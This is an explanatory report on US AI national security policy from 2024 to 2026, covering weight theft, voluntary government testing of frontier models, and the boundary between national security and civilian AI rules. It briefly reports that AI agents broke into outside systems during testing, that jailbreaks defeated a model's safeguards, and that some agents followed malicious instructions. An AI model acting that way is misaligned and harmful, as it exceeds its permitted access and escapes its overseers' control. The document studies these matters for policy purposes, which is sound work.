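Trump has gone further than Biden in offering public money. His July 2025 order told the Secretary of Commerce to start a programme of financial support for data centres, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Federal aid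 below half of a project's cost will ordinarily not trigger a national environmental review, because the White House presumes that the government does not control such a project.

### Guarding the industry from foreign states

In section 3.2, the White House stated that foreign governments "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security purposes. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used against American science, and then set out three tasks.

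The staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had until 22 January 2025 to review the government's intelligence priorities, which determine what spy agencies watch. The review was meant to give more attention to threats against AI companies and chip makers. Sullivan said the change would mean "more resources and more personnel" for the work, according to CSIS.

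For the second task, the Director of National Intelligence, working with other agencies, had until 22 April 2025 to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A node is critical if much else depends on it, such as a factory that makes most of the chips of a certain kind. The agencies then had to keep reducing the risks. The memorandum did not require them to publish the list of nodes, and publishing it would have shown attackers what to target.

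The third concerned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The committee had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, improvements in algorithms or hardware, or other secrets of building powerful AI. The R Street Institute described this as a regulatory mechanism to ban harmful transactions, which somewhat overstates the change. The committee already had the power to review such deals, and the memorandum only added factors for it to consider. That general power outlasted the memorandum.

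Section 3 contained no new export controls, the best-known American measure for keeping AI technology from China, but CSIS argues that it helped explain the existing ones. When the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chip technology in October 2022, it stressed the Chinese military's use of advanced AI chips, and some allies found that reason too narrow for so large a change. Two years later, the memorandum gave them a fuller written reason, that frontier AI as a whole was strategically important.

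### Critical technical artifacts and stolen model weights

The memorandum defined a *critical technical artifact* as information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if anyone but the developer had it. The main example was a model's weights, the numbers inside a trained system that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training data and computer code could also qualify. The list was expected to change if developers found other ways to build AI.

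A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about four and a half hours. If training cost $130 million, the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, the developer would have spent about $65 per megabyte on chips, electricity and skilled work.

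A small file of model weights can hold so much value because it records only the final result of training, a long series of adjustments that the developer paid for. A thief who copies the weights gets that result without paying for the training, can run the model immediately on far fewer chips than training required, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A stolen chip design, by contrast, is of little use without a factory able to make the chip. In a case reported in 2022, criminals breached Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and took information about its chip designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees, according to CSIS.

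Anyone who steals model weights still needs good chips and competent engineers to use them, and the weights lose value as newer models overtake them. Even so, training a model costs enough more than stealing one to justify the counter-espionage tasks. CSIS applies the same reasoning to national strategy, arguing that it makes little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China can steal them cheaply.

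A rival can also copy a model without touching the weights. In *distillation*, it sends the model many questions and trains its own system on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the rival needs only an ordinary customer's access, so securing the weights does not prevent it. Section 3.2 did not mention distillation, but Trump's NSPM-11 told security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026 to help protect their models, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Although NSPM-11 does not use the term "critical technical artifacts", the concern behind that term has carried over to the new administration more than anything else in section 3.

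### Subsidy, rivalry and dependence

If the state treats a few rich companies as strategic assets, it may end up protecting their profits. The administration's main reply was economic. Brainard said in her White House statement that the American lead came from innovative companies, talent, chip design, capital markets and plentiful computing, and that the country should not take these strengths for granted. She argued that critical technologies developed in the United States had moved offshore before because they lacked public support.

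She did not name those industries or show that AI was likely to follow them, and she acknowledged that private companies were already investing heavily. Her argument is more convincing for permits, power lines and chip plants, where companies can't solve the problem alone, than for giving the companies financial help. Biden's policy also had some protection against favouritism. Besides NAIRR and the spare computing for small firms, his January 2025 order required officials to consult the Attorney General on competition before they chose developers. Trump's order has no such step, and two of its routes to support, the $500 million and 100-megawatt thresholds, suit the largest firms best.

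Another worry is that talk of national assets feeds an arms race, because each side can cite the other's plans as a reason to hurry. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers such as NSC-68, which recommended a massive arms build-up in 1950, had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS calls the comparison imperfect because Biden was not proposing a build-up of weapons. But it also expected analysts in China and Russia to study the memorandum closely, and most of the text was about outcompeting China.

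Trump's officials openly treated AI as a race, and their AI Action Plan called for "global dominance" in it. An expert writing for CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, agreed that the United States should extend its lead but objected to the public call for dominance because "words matter". Most observers interviewed by The Hill thought the administration was not exaggerating the race. One of them, Dan Ives, is a stock market analyst, so his judgement on military danger should carry less weight than his view of the market.

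Trump's and Biden's economic advisers described the stakes of AI differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. Biden's Council wrote a year earlier that Americans could also gain from AI developed abroad, because scientific progress eventually raises living standards everywhere, though it left national security out of its analysis. If AI's economic benefits spread that easily, a race to develop it would have to be justified on military grounds.

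The last objection is that agencies may become dependent on the companies they protect. In NSPM-11 the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", though in his January 2025 order Biden had already tried to prevent lock-in for models built on federal land. Buying from several companies, as NSPM-11 requires, protects an agency if one of them fails or withdraws, but helps much less if they all use the same chips from the same factories. The 2024 policy aimed to address that problem through the agencies' list of critical nodes. In NSPM-11 the White House promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", but the public text does not order a new list.

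## Government testing of frontier models for security risks

Section 3.2 of the memorandum treated frontier models as assets that rivals might steal. Section 3.3 addressed the dangers posed by the models themselves, since a model that writes good software may also help someone hack a power company. The White House set up a scheme in which companies could volunteer new models for agencies to test. The agencies would check whether the models helped with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a new scheme that covers only hacking and is in force as of December 2026. The original scheme lost its presidential mandate on 5 June.

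### The route a model would take

The process began with a company's consent. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, was the government's main contact for developers. It had no power to demand a model. If a company agreed, the process had four steps:

1. AISI tested the model on unclassified systems before release, and could test it again afterwards. It looked for the ability to aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.
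2. The National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center, ran classified tests of how much the model could speed up cyberattacks if someone misused it.
3. The Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, tested for nuclear and radiological risks.
4. The agencies sent their results to AISI within 30 days of finishing. AISI passed findings and suggested fixes to the company, and gave feedback on its own tests to the National Security Adviser.

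The nuclear tests had to be secret because examiners can judge a model's advice on a nuclear bomb only if they know the right answer, which is often "restricted data", a category of nuclear secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act. A model might also produce such secrets on its own, so the Department of Energy had to advise the President on any action needed to prevent disclosure. The department had to test models in their original form and, where appropriate, after retraining them in ways that might make them more capable, as someone who stole the weights might do.

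| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Develop rapid classified testing for cyber risks |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy | Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it |
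| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly | AISI and Energy | Report to the President on findings, fixes and the quality of the tests |

Some of these duties were less strict than they appear. AISI only had to "pursue" its two tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could have complied even if companies refused its requests. The 30-day limit for nuclear tests applied to the government, not the company, and began only once NNSA had the model at the right level of classification. Moving a model into a classified facility could take weeks, which did not count toward the limit. The memorandum did not require a public version of any report.

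### Chemical and biological risks

Classified testing for chemical and biological risks was further off. AISI covered these risks in its unclassified tests, but the White House wanted a roadmap before classified testing began. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and AISI had until 22 May 2025 to write it, and Energy had until 21 July to start a pilot project with facilities for the classified tests.

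One reason for caution is that others could mistake the tests for "offensive capability development", and the instructions for the roadmap required safeguards against this. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a secret government programme that measures how well a machine can help design a pathogen might look from outside like preparation to make one.

The memorandum also tried to make it harder for people to act on a model's harmful advice. Agencies that built AI on biological and chemical data had until 21 June 2025 to support work on defences, such as software to screen orders for synthetic DNA and for experiments that laboratories run remotely for customers. The National Science Foundation had to bring universities and scientific publishers together on voluntary standards for publishing risky biological models and data. Guidance on computer-simulated biology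 and chemistry was due on 17 April 2026, seven weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

### Dangerous models and suitable models

Section 3.3(d) separated this testing from the tests an agency had to run before using AI itself. The agency considering a purchase, not AISI, was responsible for evaluating systems that the government might use for national security. That agency could also test a model before its public release.

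Testers looking for dangerous abilities try to get the most harmful performance out of a model, to find out what someone could do by misusing it. An agency buying a system, by contrast, wants to know whether it does one job reliably with the agency's data and staff. A weak model may be harmless to the public and still misread a satellite photograph, and a military cyber unit might want a model for the same hacking skill that alarms AISI.

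Keeping the tests separate probably also made companies more willing to take part, since a developer might hold back a model if every weakness AISI found counted against its bid for a contract. But a general could learn very little from a clean AISI result about whether to rely on the model. NSPM-11 orders a test range and common test methods for agencies.

### What the testers did

AISI signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The institutes published their findings in November. In AISI's tests, the model solved 32.5 per cent of a set of public hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best reference model. Publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore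 its rules, defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases.

In December the institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1. It solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The best reference model solved 35 per cent. Comparisons like these show how much a new model adds to what attackers already have, but not what score would make it too dangerous to release. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

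On 20 November 2024, within a month of the memorandum, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency committee for the work set out in section 3.3. AISI chaired it, and its members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share expertise and equipment and to run joint tests in fields from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

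The nuclear work, like the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began before the memorandum, which extended such work and set deadlines for it. NNSA started testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. Government testing had led to a safeguard in a commercial product, which is the kind of result section 3.3 was meant to produce.

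### From AISI to CAISSI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added evaluations of foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. The center's new mission did not include addressing risks to privacy and civil rights, which the memorandum had told the institute to do where appropriate.

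The voluntary testing continued. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

By June 2026, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the matter with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without published results, outsiders can't judge the models or the tests.

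The US testing agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's September 2026 order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next a few months, so the head of NIST is also running the agency. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News then found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will soften the agency's findings, while others expect it to gain influence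 and perhaps more money. An agency this small could use both, but its findings are less useful if the people who promote the industry can edit them.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), put the security agencies in charge. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Commerce, which led the 2024 scheme, has only a consulting role.

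The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to those partners. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) differs slightly from the order in describing a check 30 days before *public* release.

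An earlier draft reportedly set a longer window of 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

CAISI had already been testing models before release for a year under Trump, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooks when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The firm is more convincing when it says that the order, though voluntary in form, sets up a substantial system for review. That system is narrower than Biden's. The order has no provisions for chemical, biological or nuclear tests, so that work now depends on other agreements and agencies' ordinary powers.

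Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August they met more than a dozen AI companies to go through it. Gao's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), says that only those present would see the details and that models with openly downloadable weights were exempt for the time being. This exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a company can switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

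Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a hacking test would help companies train models for it and might help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsiders to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would take time and money but keep the test questions secret.

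### Who can stop a release

Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's order gave testers the power to block a model's release. Under the memorandum, AISI could tell a developer that its model might seriously harm public safety and recommend a remedy, but the developer could still release the model. Trump's order states that its testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

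Ten days after he signed it, his administration used a different method, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's models. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after releasing Fable widely, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

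Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the directive. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Gao reports that later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the result "soft compliance", meaning that the programme is voluntary in name but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

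So the testing rules' lack of a veto matters less than it did in 2024. The weakness now is that officials can intervene without a published standard, and may do so only after customers have started using a model. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked this "ad-hoc" strategy. Five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

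### Voluntary access and short tests

One argument for a voluntary scheme is that companies hold the models and know them best, and the government can start testing at once if they cooperate, without waiting for Congress. Another is that testing methods are immature, so a law that fixed today's tests in place could soon require the wrong ones. The memorandum itself required yearly reports on whether the methods were adequate. Trump also argues that heavy regulation would stifle the industry. BGR calls the June 2026 framework a workable starting point, and the participation of five leading developers in CAISI's testing gives that view some support.

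But a company can leave whenever cooperation becomes inconvenient. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with AISI, would not get access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Voluntary access is least dependable when a release is urgent or a bad result would harm the company, which may be when testing is most useful.

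Thirty days is also a short time to find out what a model can do. Testers have to learn how to get its best performance, and a skill they miss may turn up later, when millions of people are using the model or someone gives it better tools. Longer tests would delay useful products, including tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Continued testing after release, which the 2024 memorandum allowed for, would ease that trade-off.

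Even a long test just before release can come too late, because a company can cause harm with a model it has not yet offered to anyone. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. The June order lets developers consult the government this early but does not require them to.

Anthropic wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block high-risk models, according to Gao. OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard, and Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on open models. These positions suit the companies' businesses to some degree, but Anthropic's is notable because two of its models had just been blocked. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER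 Act, would give federal oversight a legal basis, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

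## Which AI uses fell under national security rules and which under civilian rules

From October 2024 to June 2026, the framework governed AI in national security systems, while OMB memoranda governed most other federal uses. Before using an AI tool, an agency had to determine which rules applied. This affected whether the agency had to list the tool publicly and whether a person harmed by the tool's output would find out. OMB's AI rules excluded national security systems, so without the framework those systems would have had only the guidelines that defence and intelligence agencies had written for themselves.

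### The exemption from 2020 to 2025

In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for federal AI, such as accuracy and transparency. The order (Federal Register, 2020) excluded "AI used in defense or national security systems", whether "in whole or in part". It also excluded the entire Pentagon and every agency wholly within the Intelligence Community, whatever systems they used. Other agencies had some freedom to exempt their own systems, because the order defined national security systems by statute "or as determined by the agency". Exempt agencies were still to follow their own principles, which the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had adopted earlier that year.

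Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 left the uses exempt from civilian rules to the memorandum. In section 4.8, the White House asked for rules on both AI in national security systems and AI used "for military and intelligence purposes", which could include military use of AI on an ordinary office computer. The framework was narrower, covering AI only as a component of a national security system.

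M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), set OMB's rules for civilian uses. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed it, and OMB issued it on 28 March 2024. It excluded "AI when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". This exemption was narrower than the one from 2020, because it no longer covered the whole Pentagon and dropped the words about an agency's own determination. It also depended on how an agency used a tool, so if an agency ran the same translation model on a public website and on a classified network, M-24-10 covered only the website. Young left the classified network to the coming memorandum, which Biden signed almost seven months later.

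Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, repeats M-24-10's exclusion word for word (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as similar to Biden's guidance in some respects but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. M-25-21 was still the civilian standard in June 2026, when Trump cited it in NSPM-11 as a model for new national security rules.

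### What makes a system a national security system

M-24-10, M-25-21 and the framework all use the definition in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). Congress carried it over from an earlier section, which the U.S. Code (2011) sets out in full. A system qualifies if it passes any one of six tests:

- **Intelligence.** Its function, operation or use "involves intelligence activities". Software that sorts intercepted messages would qualify.
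- **Cryptology.** It involves making or breaking codes, or other cryptologic work, related to national security.
- **Command and control.** It involves the command and control of military forces, as a network that carries orders to units does.
- **Weapons.** It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system, such as a missile's guidance computer.
- **Missions.** It is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". A program that plans refuelling flights for bombers might qualify.
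- **Classified information.** Agencies protect it at all times under procedures for information classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The system's purpose doesn't matter.

The current text, *44 U.S.C. § 3552*, makes an exception for routine administrative and business systems, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but the exception limits only the missions test. The Army's ordinary payroll system would not qualify, even though the Army could argue that it cannot fight without paying its soldiers. A payroll system that an agency kept classified at all times, perhaps to hide the names of undercover officers, would qualify under the classified information test. Logistics systems are harder to categorize. Counting blankets in a warehouse is routine, but a tool that directs ammunition to units in battle might involve command and control, in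 which case the exception would not apply.

The word "involves" has no threshold, so officials have to use judgement, and civilian agencies may not all be applying it the same way. In a June 2026 cybersecurity directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026), Trump ordered every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it each year. He also ordered a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies count.

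NSPM-12 adds two groups of systems to the definition, one under the Secretary of War and one under the Director of National Intelligence. This wider definition applies to cybersecurity, and M-25-21 still uses the older one. If officials adopted the wider definition for AI without changing M-25-21, some Pentagon systems would fall under both sets of AI rules.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show what the boundary meant for the people affected.

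Suppose the Army had used AI to decide who qualified for a housing allowance, and the tool had rejected a sergeant's claim. The civilian rules would have applied because the system was unclassified and routine. M-24-10 presumed that AI affected people's rights when it was used to determine pay. The Army would therefore have had to tell the sergeant that AI had contributed to the rejection. Where practicable, it would also have had to let him appeal to a human and choose to have a human make the decision instead.

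Those duties took effect on 1 December 2024 and lasted four months, until M-25-21 replaced them. M-25-21 still lists pay decisions as a high-impact use, so the sergeant should get a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But it includes no separate duty to notify him and no general right to opt out. He could not look the tool up either, because both memoranda exempt the Pentagon from listing its individual AI uses.

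Suppose border officers use an unclassified system to compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs. The system fails to match a woman with her own passport, and the officers turn her away. The civilian rules would have applied here too, because M-24-10 listed biometric decisions about border access among the uses presumed to affect rights. The Department of Homeland Security would have had to check whether the system was less accurate for some demographic groups, describe the system in a public inventory, notify the woman, and offer an appeal where practicable.

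M-25-21 keeps the public inventory and the appeal. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes risk assessments of foreign nationals, police use of biometrics, and searches for faces in public places, but no longer includes biometric checks for border access. A simple passport comparison can still qualify under the general definition if the match is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects the traveller's rights. The department would first have to decide that it does. M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the safeguards.

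Now suppose the same algorithm compares the woman's face with photographs in a classified watchlist database and wrongly identifies her as a suspected terrorist. Classification alone makes the database a national security system, so the framework applied until June 2026, and this use was on its high-impact list. The White House required the agency to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting, check for differences in accuracy between demographic groups where applicable, and keep people accountable for decisions.

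The framework did not require the agency to tell the woman about the match, let her opt out or hear her appeal. Only federal personnel had notice and appeal provisions, and those had qualifications. Agencies were to consider having officials ensure adequate complaint procedures, but she would have needed to suspect that AI was involved before complaining about it. Other laws might have given her a remedy. The framework's safeguards have not applied since 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 requires AI use to respect constitutional protections and privacy law, and orders a new policy for national security systems.

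The second and third cases could happen at the same desk, since a border camera might send one image to both systems. Each rulebook covered the AI functions in a system, not the whole system, so a single refusal of entry could fall partly under each. M-24-10 required notice only as far as other law and government policy allowed, so the woman might have learned about the failed passport match but not about the watchlist.

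### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the framework's extra provisions for federal personnel. None of the safeguards in the OMB columns was binding on intelligence agencies.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024 to April 2025) | M-25-21 (from April 2025) | The framework (October 2024 to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Much the same test, under the single label "high-impact" | AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights, safety or international norms |
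| **Safeguards** | Impact assessment, real-world tests, independent evaluation, monitoring, training, human oversight; bias checks and public consultation for uses affecting rights | Tests, impact assessment with independent review, monitoring, training, human oversight, user feedback; small pilots exempt under conditions | Similar assessments, tests, training and oversight; bias checks; independent evaluation "to the extent practicable" |
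| **Public inventory** | Yearly, except for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Yearly, with the same exceptions | None required; yearly list of high-impact uses to the National Security Adviser |
| **Notice and appeal** | Individual notice; appeal and opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal when appropriate; no individual notice or general opt-out | None for the public |
| **Waivers** | By the Chief AI Officer, with yearly certification; report to OMB within 30 days; public summary | The same | By the Chief AI Officer for up to one year, renewable; report to the National Security Adviser within three days; public totals only |

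The framework also drew on the civilian rules. Its high-impact list included the uses in Appendix I of OMB's M-24-10 if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with M-25-21, which had a shorter list in a different place, but the framework continued to cite the rescinded appendix for the next fourteen months.

### Uses that neither rulebook properly covered

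The White House was not quite right when it said in the framework that either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework would govern "all AI use by federal agencies".

Intelligence agencies were the largest problem. If the CIA had used AI to screen job applications on an unclassified website that did not count as a national security system, M-24-10 would have applied, since it covered nearly every federal agency, and the CIA would have needed a Chief AI Officer. But the memo exempted the Intelligence Community from listing its AI uses individually and from all the minimum safeguards for risky AI, which it only encouraged intelligence agencies to follow. M-24-10 therefore would not have required the CIA to test the screening tool. M-25-21 has the same exception.

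The framework is unclear about whether it filled this gap. Its scope clause limited it to AI inside a national security system, which would leave the website out. But its bans and safeguards applied to "covered agencies", which the memorandum defined to include intelligence agencies without mentioning any system. On that reading, the framework covered the website too. The narrower reading seems better because the scope clause is more specific. Even under the narrower reading, the memorandum separately required heads of intelligence agencies to monitor and reduce the risks of their AI.

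The gap was probably small in practice. Most of what an intelligence agency does "involves intelligence activities", so most of its AI would have fallen under the framework. The most likely exceptions are ordinary office work, public websites and recruitment, where the gap still matters to rejected applicants.

A second gap in coverage involved the President's staff. M-24-10 applied to the Executive Office of the President but excluded national security systems, and the framework that covered those systems did not apply to the Executive Office. As a result, neither set of rules applied if National Security Council staff used AI on a classified network of their own.

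The framework also left out several activities on purpose:

- **Weapons.** It referred AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of that directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NSPM-11 ordered an update.
- **Research.** Basic and applied research was exempt unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application for the agency.
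- **Vendor evaluation.** An agency could try out a product solely to decide whether to buy it, provided that it did not already use the product in its operations.
- **Controlled testing.** An agency could run a system under controlled conditions to carry out the tests the framework required. Otherwise it would have needed test results before it could start testing.
- **Examining a target's AI.** The framework did not cover the evaluation of an AI product whose provider was a possible target of law enforcement or national security action. Analysts could take apart a hostile state's model without treating it as their own tool.
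- **General rules and standards.** Regulations for AI outside government, and test methods meant for general use, were exempt as well.

Most of these exclusions came from M-24-10, but the framework broadened the one for vendor evaluation and controlled testing. M-24-10 exempted these activities only from its minimum safeguards and warned agencies not to apply the exemption to real-world use unless the rules specifically allowed it. The framework exempted them entirely and did not repeat the warning.

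The weapons clause was less clear. It appeared at the end of the high-impact list and did not state that Directive 3000.09 was the only policy for such weapons. One of the framework's bans concerned estimates of civilian casualties before a strike, so the framework must have been meant to cover at least some uses of force. Most likely, the directive replaced the high-impact safeguards for weapons, but the bans still applied.

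### Whether separate rules were justified

In the memorandum, the White House based its approach to these rules on agencies' "diverse authorities and missions" and the pace of technological change. It also wanted the rules to protect classified information and respect the President's authority as Commander in Chief.

Agencies have good reason to keep some facts about their AI from the public. A list of an intelligence agency's AI tools could help a foreign spy service work out what the United States can detect, and a notice could warn a suspect. M-24-10 already let agencies leave sensitive uses out of the public inventory and delay notice during an active investigation. The need for secrecy justifies reporting to officials with security clearances rather than the public, but it doesn't justify testing a watchlist less carefully than a payroll tool.

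The argument from command authority is that a budget office should not set conditions on military operations. The Deputies Committee, where the Pentagon has a seat, is a more natural place to settle them. This is a better reason to have another body write the rules than to change what they require. OMB also works for the President, who could have approved identical safeguards through either body.

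Speed matters most in combat, where consulting affected communities, as M-24-10 required for some uses, would make no sense. Waivers could solve much of this problem. M-24-10 let a Chief AI Officer waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the framework allowed waivers in almost the same words. The security agencies also had less time to prepare, with 180 days to start following the framework's safeguards, compared with 248 days for agencies under M-24-10.

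The main argument against separate rules is that the most serious uses got the weaker protection. The woman on the watchlist could have lost her liberty but had no right to be told, while the sergeant, who stood to lose some money, did have that right. The public also had less say in the framework than in M-24-10, which OMB published in draft and opened to written comments for about a month, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The memorandum required only the Deputies Committee's approval for the framework.

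The framework was stricter than M-24-10 in some respects, though. It banned certain uses outright, which M-24-10 did not, and its waivers expired after a year unless the Chief AI Officer renewed them. The testing rules were roughly comparable. The objection is strongest on notice, appeal and publicity, because these let someone outside the agency find a mistake. A person on a classified watchlist may know facts that would clear her, but she can't offer them if nobody tells her about the match.

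Because the rules were separate, agencies could also avoid OMB's stricter publicity requirements by moving a tool to a classified system, where OMB's rules would not apply. Few officials would do this for that reason alone, because classified systems are slow to approve and awkward to use, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had.

A single set of safeguards with separate reporting channels would remove most of that incentive. Biden took a step toward this by requiring the framework to be as consistent as possible with OMB's policies. Trump also wants the new national security rules to "maximize consistency" with civilian ones, to the extent appropriate. But the civilian rules are now those in M-25-21, so the new rules could match them closely and still not require anyone to tell the woman at the border that AI had flagged her.

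## The prohibited uses

The White House framework listed nine purposes for which covered agencies could not use AI. A Chief AI Officer could waive the safeguards on a high-impact use but could not waive a ban. An agency that wanted to do something on the list therefore had to argue that the ban didn't apply, so the qualifying words in each ban mattered. The list lapsed on 5 June 2026, and NSPM-11 has a shorter one.

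Two general rules preceded the list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI in ways that violated domestic or international law or that posed "unacceptable levels of risk". The White House did not define "unacceptable".

| Agencies could not use AI to | Main qualifier | What the ban added |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising rights such as free speech and assembly | "based solely on" | Some protection beyond existing law |
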